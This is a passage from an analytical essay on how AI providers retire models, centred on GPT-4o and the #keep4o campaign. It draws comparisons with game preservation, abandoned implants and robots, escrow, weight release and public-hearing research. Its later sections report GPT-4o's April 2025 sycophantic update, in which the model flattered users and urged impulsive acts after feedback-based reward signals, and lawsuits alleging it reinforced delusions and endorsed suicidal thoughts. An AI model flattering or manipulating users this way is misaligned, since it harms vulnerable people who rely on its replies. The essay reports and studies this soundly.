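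The cost objection is weaker than it looks, because the campaigners' request covered only new games, and designing a new game to work after its servers shut down is much easier than rebuilding an old one. The Commission gave no estimate of the cost per game. Consumer groups also pointed out that some single-player games connect to the publisher's servers only to check that the player has a genuine copy, so removing that check should be fairly easy. The licensing objection is stronger. A publisher could negotiate a permanent licence for a car's name and shape, but the manufacturer would presumably charge more for it.

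The European Commission also argued that consumer law already protects players. If someone pays in advance for five years and the publisher stops after four, the publisher owes a refund for the fifth. If the contract sets no end date, the refund depends on how long a consumer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how this works.

Many people want to keep using abandoned software more than they want a refund. Consumer groups told the Commission that players mainly wanted to keep their games, and #keep4o posters similarly asked for access far more often than for compensation.

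According to the Commission, a publisher that has decided to discontinue a game must tell consumers, because the news could affect whether they buy anything else in the game. This part of its reasoning could help AI users more, since the same rule might stop an AI provider from keeping quiet about a retirement it had already decided on.

### The campaign after the refusal

The campaigners now hope to amend the Digital Fairness Act, a wider consumer law the Commission is preparing. According to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026), Scott said that 45 members of the European Parliament had signed a call for legislation and that a majority supported the cause. He also thought Parliament could pass a law without the Commission's approval, but Parliament can amend a proposal only after the Commission has made one.

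The Commission plans to start talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct. EGDF, the European game developers' federation, welcomed the idea and wants a code that small firms can follow and that helps museums and archives take over old games. A code could improve notice and labelling, but a publisher under financial pressure could ignore it.

In France, the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft in March 2026, alleging that it had misled buyers about how long *The Crew* would last. Ubisoft says buyers paid for limited access and did not own the game (Aaj News, *EU rules out mandate to keep video games playable, seeks voluntary code*, 2026). The British government has said it has no plans to change the law (Rodriguez-Amat, *Stop Killing Videogames*, 2026).

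The campaign came closer to a law in California, where a bill would have made publishers give 60 days' notice and then offer either a refund or a way to keep playing. It passed the state assembly 43 to 16 but failed in a senate committee, with four votes for, three against and four abstentions, according to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*. In October, Representative Ritchie Torres took the issue to Congress with the Power to the Players Act. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules under which buying a game means owning it, according to TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026).

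Even if these bills passed, they would do little for chatbot users. The California bill excluded subscription and free games, and ChatGPT is available only by subscription or for free. The campaign's moral case also rests on people having paid once for something that the seller later disabled, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber has received each month of service they paid for.

Games and ChatGPT also differ technically. Someone who buys a game usually has most of it on their own machine. Fans of *The Crew* already had its cars, roads and sounds, so they were able to write a replacement for the missing server and make the game playable again in 2025. ChatGPT's users have no part of GPT-4o, so they could not rebuild it, however skilled they were.

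### An implant and a robot

People can depend physically on abandoned technology. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave crude sight to people blinded by retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a wearable processor, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that more than 350 people had received one.

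Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went bankrupt. The implants could keep working only as long as the glasses and processor did, and users whose equipment broke had to hunt for spares. Removing the implant required more surgery, but leaving it in could complicate other medical care, because doctors who wanted to do an MRI had trouble finding anyone at the company to ask whether it was safe.

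These patients had a stronger claim than any chatbot user, because they had undergone surgery on the company's assurance and could not switch to a rival. But a right to be consulted would have helped them very little, since Second Sight was running out of money. They needed spare parts, repair manuals and someone who understood the device, and the company would have had to arrange for these while it could still afford to.

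Embodied, another Californian company, sold a $799 robot called Moxie that talked with children aged about five to ten, many of whom grew fond of it. In December 2024 Embodied told parents it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on an online language model for conversation, so it would soon stop talking. The company said it couldn't offer refunds and gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

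Moxie's owners fared better than the Argus patients. Before its servers closed, Embodied sent the robots an update that let them connect to OpenMoxie, free software that a parent could run on a home computer. Running it required some technical skill, and a robot that missed the update could not connect later. OpenMoxie also used OpenAI's models through a paid account, so families still depended on another company's API. If OpenAI retires the model that a family has chosen, the robot's manner may change again.

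Embodied's staff put this update together in the company's last weeks, and families were lucky that they did. A company that sells talking robots for children could prepare such an update before it sells the first robot.

### Character.AI changes hands

A failing service can also survive by finding a buyer. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will keep running and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

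For an adult attached to a companion, this is much better than closure, but the buyer could still replace the models behind the characters or close the service later. After someone bought the company behind Soulmate, its users learned that the app would shut down.

The sale also exposes a conflict between continuity and privacy. A companion without its record of past conversations may seem like a stranger, yet those conversations are among the most intimate data a company can hold. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Asking each adult user whether to transfer or delete their history would respect both interests, though some users would not see the question.

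US bankruptcy law gives users a little protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data, the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise on privacy before it can approve a sale that breaks the policy. Nobody has a similar duty to speak for users who want the service to continue unchanged, and the court's main concern is getting creditors paid.

### How escrow works

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use source-code escrow to prepare for the supplier's failure. Customers normally get only the finished program, not the source code that programmers write and edit. An independent escrow agent keeps a copy of that code and gives it to the customer if certain things go wrong.

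1. Deposit: the supplier gives the agent the source code, instructions for turning it into a working program, and a list of the other software it needs. It should update the deposit with each new version.
2. Trigger: the contract says what allows a release. Usual triggers are insolvency, closure of the business and failure to maintain the product.
3. Claim: the customer tells the agent that a trigger has occurred. The supplier has a short time to object, and an arbitrator or court settles any dispute.
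4. Release: the customer gets the deposit, usually with permission to maintain the software for its own use but not to sell it.

Releasing source code from escrow often fails to restore a service. The deposit may be years out of date or lack a password or a component that the supplier's staff took for granted. Even a complete deposit doesn't help much if the customer has no programmers who can understand it, and the people who wrote the code may already have other jobs. Escrow agents sell tests in which they try to build the program from the deposit, but many customers don't buy them.

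Hosted services are even harder to keep running, because they also need servers, customers' data and accounts with other companies. Some escrow agents therefore also hold the login details for a supplier's cloud account, so they can keep paying the bills for a few months. That would have helped Moxie's owners more than the source code alone.

A model is easier to store than most software in one respect, because nobody has to understand its weights to run them. Besides the weights, the deposit would need the software that runs the model, the system prompt and any safety filters. An agent could check the deposit by asking the stored copy and the live model the same fixed set of questions and comparing their answers. For a companion app, the user's stored memories would also matter, and users could keep those themselves.

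It is hard to choose what should trigger the release. Releasing weights only on insolvency would not have helped GPT-4o's users, because OpenAI is still in business. But if the contract also covered ordinary retirement, providers would be agreeing to give up every model they make. Insolvency is the more realistic trigger, and it would fill a gap in Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights, which lasts only as long as the company does. The agent could then release the weights to a single host that agreed to run the model safely, which would be less risky than publishing them.

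### Access on request

Johnson and Obradovich made an early proposal for retired models in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They accepted that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but wanted to balance it against the value of preserving the models and letting scientists compare versions.

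Researchers have suggested that a company could load an old model whenever someone asked for it. The people who asked would pay for access and monitoring, and the price would discourage anyone without a good reason. Lawmakers would ensure that developers faced no penalty for continuing to offer an outdated model. The researchers also considered releasing the weights outright, or having a public body or outside company host old models from many developers, which would spread the cost.

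vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay that summarises these ideas, calls them reasonable but unrealistic. Its author objects that companies have little incentive to keep embarrassing models available and could turn away a journalist who wanted to expose one. The author also doubts that enough people would pay to support a shared host. The first objection is a good reason to let someone other than the company decide who gets access. The doubt about demand is probably right for a commercial host, but national libraries preserve plenty of things that few people would pay to see.

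The legal protection should be narrower than it is in the essay's summary. A researcher who asks for an old model probably knows about its faults. The same protection should not cover a company that keeps selling a model to the public after learning that it harms people.

Access on request suits a scientist who needs to run 5,000 questions once. It would be of little use to someone who talks to GPT-4o every evening, because the company would have to keep the model loaded or make them wait for it to load. Restricted research access would exclude that person. They would need paid legacy access, which OpenAI gave its subscribers for six months, or a copy of the model that somebody else could run.

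| Remedy | Who pays for the hardware | Trade secrets | Misuse | Correction or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legacy access | Users, perhaps with a subsidy | Safe with the provider | Provider can monitor use | Possible at any time |
| Restricted research access | Researchers or their funders | Mostly safe | Low, if someone screens applicants | Possible at any time |
| Escrowed weights | Nobody until release, then the new host | Safe until release | Depends on who receives them | Possible if one host has the only copy |
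| Released weights | Whoever runs the model | Exposed | Nobody can monitor every copy | Impossible |

### The campaign to release GPT-4o

GPT-4o's supporters have come to prefer the last of these. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal for "archival open weights" that BlueBeba, the pseudonym of a long-standing #keep4o campaigner, published on X on 7 October 2026. BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt a policy for archiving retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. OpenAI would keep its training data, training methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compares this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe, and complains that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away.

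Others had already made similar requests. A petition in February called for a release under a non-commercial research licence. In July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital-rights group, asked for the March 2025 version to be released under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. By 11 October, the February petition had 472 signatures, while an older one to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930. The older petition started ten months earlier, but most supporters probably want the app they knew rather than a model to run themselves.

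Users wouldn't necessarily have to run a retired model themselves, because a hosting company could run it for them. The vale.rocks essay warns that consumer hardware may be unable to run such a model, which is likely. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of its weights multiplied by the space each one takes. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each would need 400 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has.

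Elon Musk's company xAI set a useful precedent in August 2025 when it released the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model. The files took up about 500 gigabytes, and xAI told users to run the model on eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. If eight such chips cost $16 an hour to rent, running them all month would cost about $11,700, or $58 each for 200 people. That is expensive for a chatbot but affordable for some. Rounding the weights would lower the cost but might change the personality that people were trying to save.

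The Grok release also shows that a company may be willing to give away an old model. xAI's licence forbade people to use it to train other models, which offers some protection against competitors. But a licence can't stop a rival from studying the weights, so BlueBeba's comparison fails here. Anyone who has a model's weights can see how it was designed and copy it as often as they like. A model can be too expensive to keep running and still contain what the vale.rocks essay calls "special sauce" that newer models share. OpenAI could reduce this problem by waiting a few years to release GPT-4o's weights, but that would not help people who miss the model now.

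Misuse is harder to judge. The opensource4o coalition relies on OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, which rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings are relevant, and stronger models with open weights are already available to criminals. But OpenAI also rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, though only just. The report also predates the version the coalition wants by seven months, and it assessed a model that OpenAI would continue to control.

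Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI therefore trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result. OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-4o, but it would not cover the harm that families have alleged in court, which arose in long, emotional conversations. If GPT-4o were released, a start-up could use it to build a companion app for teenagers without age checks or any way to send a person in distress to a safer model.

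OpenAI could do nothing about that app except perhaps enforce its licence. The company reversed GPT-4o's sycophantic update within days, whereas a fault in released weights would remain in every copy. That permanence appeals to attached users because nobody could change the model again without their consent. But they would be accepting the risk for themselves and also for people who had never heard of the campaign.

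Paid legacy access is much less risky than releasing a model's weights, and for most attached users it would also be closer to what they lost. The case for releasing weights is stronger when the model has no record of harming vulnerable users and its design is too old to be of much value to rivals.

The coalition also asked, more modestly, that OpenAI publicly promise not to delete GPT-4o while it decides. Storing 500 gigabytes costs less than $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices, and a promise would reveal no secrets and put nobody at risk. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded by 11 October.

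## Could a small group of attached users capture the decision?

The campaign to save GPT-4o has lasted more than a year, though only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users joined it. If users had a formal say in replacing models, campaigners like these would probably use it far more than anyone else. They could then capture the decision, controlling it at the expense of the wider public it should serve.

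### Why small groups organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups with a shared interest organise and others don't. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Someone will still act if their own share of the benefit is worth more than the effort. This happens more often in small groups, where each share is large.

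In the invented example from the discussion of utilities, each of an old model's last 200 users received a subsidy of $294 a month, which cost the provider's two million other subscribers about 3 cents each. Someone who stands to lose $294 a month might well spend a weekend writing to the company, but nobody would bother to write over 3 cents.

George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulators often end up serving the industry they regulate, because its firms have the most at stake. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since 1938. The existing airlines gained a great deal from this, while each passenger paid a little more for a ticket.

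In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson used the term "client politics" for this pattern, in which a few people benefit from a policy and many share the burden. Where the burden also falls on a small group, he expected "interest-group politics", a fight between two organised sides.

Most retirement disputes are closer to interest-group politics than to client politics, because subscribers aren't the only ones with a stake. The provider makes the decision, and it also has a lot to lose, since keeping an old model takes up chips and staff time and may lead to lawsuits. Attached users therefore face a much stronger opponent than the airlines did. But if they pay enough that the provider wants to keep the model too, there may be nobody involved in the decision who represents the people the model could harm. Some of those people can organise. GPT-4o had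 drawn at least nine lawsuits in the United States by February 2026, according to BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026). However, people whom a model will harm next year don't know it yet, so they have no reason to organise now.

Olson's theory doesn't fit #keep4o perfectly. One more post makes almost no difference to OpenAI's decision, so he would have expected most of GPT-4o's users to stay silent, and most probably did. But posting takes very little effort, and it brings people into contact with others who share their loss. Olson called rewards that only participants receive "selective incentives". By 10 February 2026 the campaign was organised enough to issue a press release, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), in which it described itself as a global coalition of users and developers.

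### Who speaks at planning meetings?

Some of the best evidence on who uses a right to be heard comes from housing. Local boards in Massachusetts hold public hearings on housing projects that the zoning rules don't automatically allow. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of hearings held from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston, and recorded what 3,123 people said about projects of more than one home.

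Of the comments, 63% opposed the project and only 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 state referendum, 56% of voters in these places chose to keep a law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. In Cambridge, the most favourable town, 80% of voters wanted to keep it, but only 40% of comments supported new housing.

The researchers matched most of the speakers to the voter register. Speakers were 59 years old on average and had voted in about half of elections, while other voters were 51 on average and had voted in 27%. Women made up 43% of speakers and 51% of voters. In the town of Arlington, where the researchers checked property records, renters were 39% of residents but 22% of speakers.

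The comparison with the referendum exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the two questions differ. A voter can support a law on affordable housing and still object to a building next door, as Einstein and colleagues expected many people to do. They also measured who spoke, not how often the boards did what the speakers wanted. A housing lawyer told them that wealthy older residents controlled the towns, but that is one person's opinion. The study is strong evidence that open hearings attract an unrepresentative group, but weaker evidence that the group gets what it wants.

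The rules for giving notice probably contribute to the imbalance. The town must write to the owners of property within 300 feet, who have the most to lose. People who might move into the new homes often live elsewhere and may never hear of the meeting. An AI provider would create a similar imbalance if it told an old model's users about a consultation but not the people waiting for the capacity that model took up.

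Recruiting a more varied set of speakers might not have helped much. Age and sex helped predict who came to a meeting, but not who opposed the project. Making attendance easier did not help much either. When the same towns later held meetings online, speakers were still older and more likely to own their homes than other voters.

### How many people were behind #keep4o?

A few people can produce a very large number of posts, because posting takes seconds rather than the evening it takes to speak at a hearing. Both studies of #keep4o counted accounts as well as posts.

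| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days in August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482 | 61,846 |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Posts per account | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| Includes replies | Yes | No |

Accounts in Wu's data averaged 9.9 posts over eight months, or about one every 25 days. In Lai's nine days, the average account posted about every two days, though many of those posts were replies. Wu's higher average per account therefore doesn't mean that the campaigners became more active.

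A few accounts in Lai's data also posted far more than average. The ten most active averaged about 42 posts each, and the busiest posted 79 times. The other 371 averaged fewer than three, and 55% of all accounts posted only once. Only 17% of speakers at the planning meetings appeared at more than one.

A company that judged the strength of feeling by the number of posts would be badly misled, since Wu's total is ten times the number of accounts. But most people who cared about GPT-4o may never have used the hashtag, so the ratio doesn't show that few people cared. Nor does it show that the busiest accounts were fake, since someone who has lost a companion has an obvious reason to post every day. Lai left automated accounts in the data, so we can't tell how many there were.

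The number of supporters is even harder to estimate from other signs of support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that during Altman's live podcast appearance in February 2026, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. A few hundred people could have sent them.

### What does 0.1% mean?

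When OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it didn't say how many people used ChatGPT each day, so journalists had to guess how many users that was.

BBC News applied the 0.1% figure to 100 million weekly users and got 100,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez got the same answer from an estimated 100 million daily users. An article on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, used 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. The BBC's user count was far too low. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published four weeks after the retirement announcement, reported more than 900 million weekly users.

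The count of 800,000 applies a daily percentage to a weekly total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* defines a weekly user as someone who has sent a message in the past seven days, and many of those people don't open the app on a given day. The count is right only if OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, but it more likely meant 0.1% of the people who used ChatGPT that day, which gives a lower number. However, someone who used GPT-4o twice a week would be missing from most daily counts, so the total number of people who used it was higher than any daily figure.

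A bigger problem is that most people in the denominator couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying users could select it after August 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, or about 59 million people who might have had the choice. The table shows what share of them chose GPT-4o on a typical day, under different readings of OpenAI's percentage.

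| 0.1% of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 59 million paying users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million daily users (the press estimate) | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 300 million daily users | 300,000 | 0.5% |
| 600 million daily users | 600,000 | 1.0% |
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.5% |

The first row is hard to believe because it implies that only one in nine weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day. A plausible share is 0.5% to 1%, five to ten times OpenAI's figure. It would be even higher if some paid plans did not include GPT-4o.

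Even 1% is a small minority, and OpenAI was right that the vast majority had moved on. But a group that small could easily win an open vote. Suppose that 300,000 of the 59 million paying users want to keep a model and one in five of them votes. Suppose also that turnout among the other 58.7 million is 0.06%, the rate in Facebook's last user vote. The model's supporters would win by about 60,000 votes to 35,000, even if all the other voters opposed them.

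### When a minority has most to lose

Giving each subscriber one vote can also retire a model that is worth keeping. The invented provider's old model might have 1,000 users left and cost $64,000 a month to run. If each user would pay $100 a month to keep it, the model is worth $100,000 a month to them, much more than it costs. But if the provider capped their charge at $10 a month and the two million other subscribers had to cover the rest, those subscribers might vote to end the arrangement to save less than 3 cents each a month.

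Charging the 1,000 users $64 each would avoid the problem, since they would still rather pay than lose the model. It would also answer the objection about capture, at least as far as money is concerned, because a group that pays the full cost of what it asked for takes nothing from the other subscribers. Capture becomes a real concern when the group wants other people to pay, or when keeping the model puts other people at risk.

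Charging the full cost is harder to defend when someone needs a model because of a disability. Ability to pay depends on income as well as need, and disabled people are poorer on average. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, one user told the company, "You are deprecating a vital accessibility aid" (*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

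Of the 41 people who told BBC News they were mourning GPT-4o, 12 said it had helped with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in a way that other chatbots could not. A woman who has trouble recognising faces used it to follow films with more than four characters, and another, with severe dyslexia, used it to read labels in shops. One user, Ursie Hart, collected testimony from 160 people who relied on GPT-4o as a companion or an accessibility tool.

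Share of use is a poor test of this kind of need. Few passengers at a railway station use a wheelchair, but that isn't a good reason to remove the lift. Disability law in many countries requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, even if few customers need them.

These accounts don't establish that GPT-4o was irreplaceable, since the BBC heard from people who already felt that it was. Newer models can probably read a shop label at least as well. It would be much harder to replace what GPT-4o did for a woman who finds everyday noises overwhelming and said it calmed her by making her laugh. A provider could test the successor on each task and fix what problems it could before retiring the old model, but it would first have to learn that the tasks existed, which it can't do from a usage figure.

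### Does being heard make a loss easier to accept?

Most attached users would still lose their model after a hearing, so it matters whether the hearing itself helps them. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts in 1984, and re-interviewed about half of them a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that their support for these authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. A chance to state their case was part of what people meant by fairness.

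Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested whether people value giving their opinion even when it can't influence the decision. They set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the target was fixed, some could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

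Holding a hearing after a company has made up its mind can backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that voice could make people less satisfied with an unfavourable decision if they also learned that their peers thought it unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. It is a serious risk with AI models because users who fail to persuade OpenAI can find thousands of people under a hashtag who agree with them. People may also suspect that a hearing is for show when the company profits from the decision. They would have less reason to suspect this of a judge.

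The research on fairness mostly concerns trust in whoever made the decision. A hearing might improve users' opinion of OpenAI without making them miss a companion any less. But trust did matter to the protesters. In Wu's data, OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company was the most common main subject, at 15.3% of interpretable posts, followed by people's experiences with GPT-4o, at 14.9%.

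Using a hearing to keep people calm is also somewhat uncomfortable. Robert MacCoun warned in a 2005 review of procedural fairness that people may accept a bad outcome when the process makes them feel respected. Satisfaction after a hearing is therefore weak evidence that the decision was right.

A provider can reduce the risk of frustration by being honest about what users can still change. Asking them whether to retire a model after reassigning its chips would be worse than not asking. If the provider can't afford to keep the model, it should say so at the start and ask about things that remain open, such as the retirement date, the price of legacy access or the faults people have found in the successor.

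### Hearing from people who don't turn up

The most direct safeguard against an unrepresentative turnout is to survey a random sample of users instead of waiting for volunteers. A single sample would include too few users of the old model. If they make up 0.5% of subscribers, a sample of 1,000 would include only about five of them. The provider should draw one sample from the old model's users and another from everyone else, and publish the results separately. With 1,000 replies from each group, the margin of error for each would be about three percentage points.

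Attached users would still be more likely to reply. Pollsters often correct for this by age and sex, but the Massachusetts results suggest that this could miss the difference that matters. An AI provider knows how often each person used the model, so it can check whether the people who replied were heavier users than those who didn't and, if so, give heavier users' answers less weight. People who never used the old model can't judge what it was good at, but the provider can still ask whether they would accept a slightly higher price or slower answers so that others could keep it.

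A paid advocate could speak for people who don't reply. But an advocate who represented only attached users might make capture worse, by winning them benefits at other subscribers' expense. An advocate would be more useful for people missing from the debate, such as future users and those the old model might harm.

At the Massachusetts hearings, the developer was often the only person who spoke in favour of new housing. Einstein and colleagues note that a developer's financial stake makes them a poor witness to the public benefit. A provider that argues for retiring an expensive model has the same problem, even when it is right. The advocate would need a fixed term and budget, so that the provider couldn't dismiss them for disagreeing.

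Disclosure rules would help with fake or paid support. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet companies from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated more than 8.5 million of them, and one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million supporting net neutrality.

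Other companies could have a commercial motive to interfere in a model's retirement. A hosting company might profit from the release of the model's weights, and a rival might benefit if OpenAI had to keep using chips to run an old model. Organised groups should therefore have to say who funds them. Neither study of #keep4o investigated whether anyone paid for posts.

An AI provider can exclude fake accounts more easily than the FCC could, because it can ask for views inside its own app and accept one reply from each account that has used the model. This would also protect genuine campaigners. In some of the #keep4o posts that Wu classed as objecting to stigma, users complained that people had dismissed the campaigners as spam or fake accounts.

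Making the process advisory limits the damage if a small group captures it, but doesn't fully protect the decision. The residents who spoke at planning meetings had no vote either, and boards still heard mostly opposition. As GPT-4o's return in August 2025 showed, a loud group can already influence a company without any formal process. A consultation based on random samples might therefore leave the decision less open to capture than it is now.

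Advisory status also makes the frustration effect more likely, because users may conclude that the company never meant to listen. To avoid this, the provider could commit to publishing the results with its decision and answering the main objections in writing. If 70% of the old model's users reported that the successor failed at something they needed, the provider could still go ahead with the replacement, but it would have to explain why.

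## Would hearing users delay safety changes?

Surveying users and answering their objections takes time, and a dangerous model keeps doing harm in the meantime. OpenAI corrected a fault in GPT-4o within days, but it kept selling the model for six months while families sued over deaths they blamed on it. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much harm the model does each extra day.

### The April 2025 update

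On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Users' ratings helped cause the fault. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks its changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

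OpenAI then let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had no time to consult users, and little need to. People had used the new version for less than a week, so few could have come to depend on it, and the rollback returned them to the model they had before.

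Notice would have been more useful before the launch, which OpenAI hadn't announced. A few weeks' warning would have given the company time to investigate its testers' doubts while users kept the previous version, which worked better. A rule that requires notice before every change therefore delays new faults as well as corrections.

Users also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI was watching their feedback that weekend, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it thanked those who had spoken up. A written complaint can explain what the model did, unlike a thumbs-up, which records only that someone liked an answer. OpenAI later promised to let volunteers test some updates before launch, to announce even subtle changes, and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

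### Routing sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI tried a narrower correction, routing some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. Its announcement on 2 September cited conversations with signs of acute distress as an example. Wu records that on 27 September Turley described a wider category, "sensitive and emotional topics", and said the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 mid-chat.

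The wider wording matters because many people chose GPT-4o to talk about their feelings. A widow who wants to talk about her husband isn't necessarily in danger, but she might lose the model she picked as soon as she mentioned him. Many #keep4o posters asked OpenAI to stop such changes.

More than three weeks passed between the announcement and Turley's explanation. OpenAI could have used that time to ask users and clinicians where to draw the line between sadness and danger, without delaying the routing. It could also have started with the clearest emergencies and consulted people about the rest.

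### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could handle them (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). He paused them until a judge was assigned to the whole group. OpenAI supported the grouping, but two of the plaintiffs opposed it.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that it designed ChatGPT to make people dependent, through its memory of intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and constant availability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the firms that brought the suits, describes their shared issue as whether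 GPT-4o is a defective product.

Five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The estate of an elderly Connecticut woman killed by her son brought another of the twelve, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid beliefs about her. She had never chosen to use GPT-4o, so a survey of its users would not have reached her.

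The litigation is still growing. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the suicide of a 15-year-old, and said it expected them to join the group. Eight states, including Arizona and Iowa, sued OpenAI separately the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas also sued that month, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

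Some of the newer claims may concern models other than GPT-4o. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce her anti-seizure medicine. She died in 2026, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by mid-February, so she may have been using a newer model.

No court appears to have decided yet whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these deaths. The suits are good evidence that severe harm is possible, because they describe particular conversations that a court can examine, but they can't show how common such harm is or whether another model would have done better. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have taken their own lives whichever model they used.

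### What has OpenAI measured?

In a 27 October 2025 post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that clinicians who reviewed answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable answers from a revised GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

In an automated test described in the same post, the revised GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines on emotional reliance 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose hard examples, so neither model would have failed as often in ordinary use. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the previous GPT-5 in August. That version may well have reduced unhealthy reliance, as OpenAI had said, but it still had a serious weakness in the same area.

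The company ran these tests on its own products and graded the model's answers without tracking what happened to users afterward. A colder model could score well and still leave a lonely person worse off. Even so, the comparison with GPT-4o is the most direct evidence that replacing the model made conversations safer.

### Can a fault create its own defenders?

A model's fault can make people want to keep it. For sycophancy, the argument is:

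1. A sycophantic model pleases people by agreeing with them and praising them.
2. People grow attached to a model that pleases them.
3. Attached people are the most likely to protest when the company corrects or removes the model.
4. So a protest is likely whether the model was helping its users or harming them.

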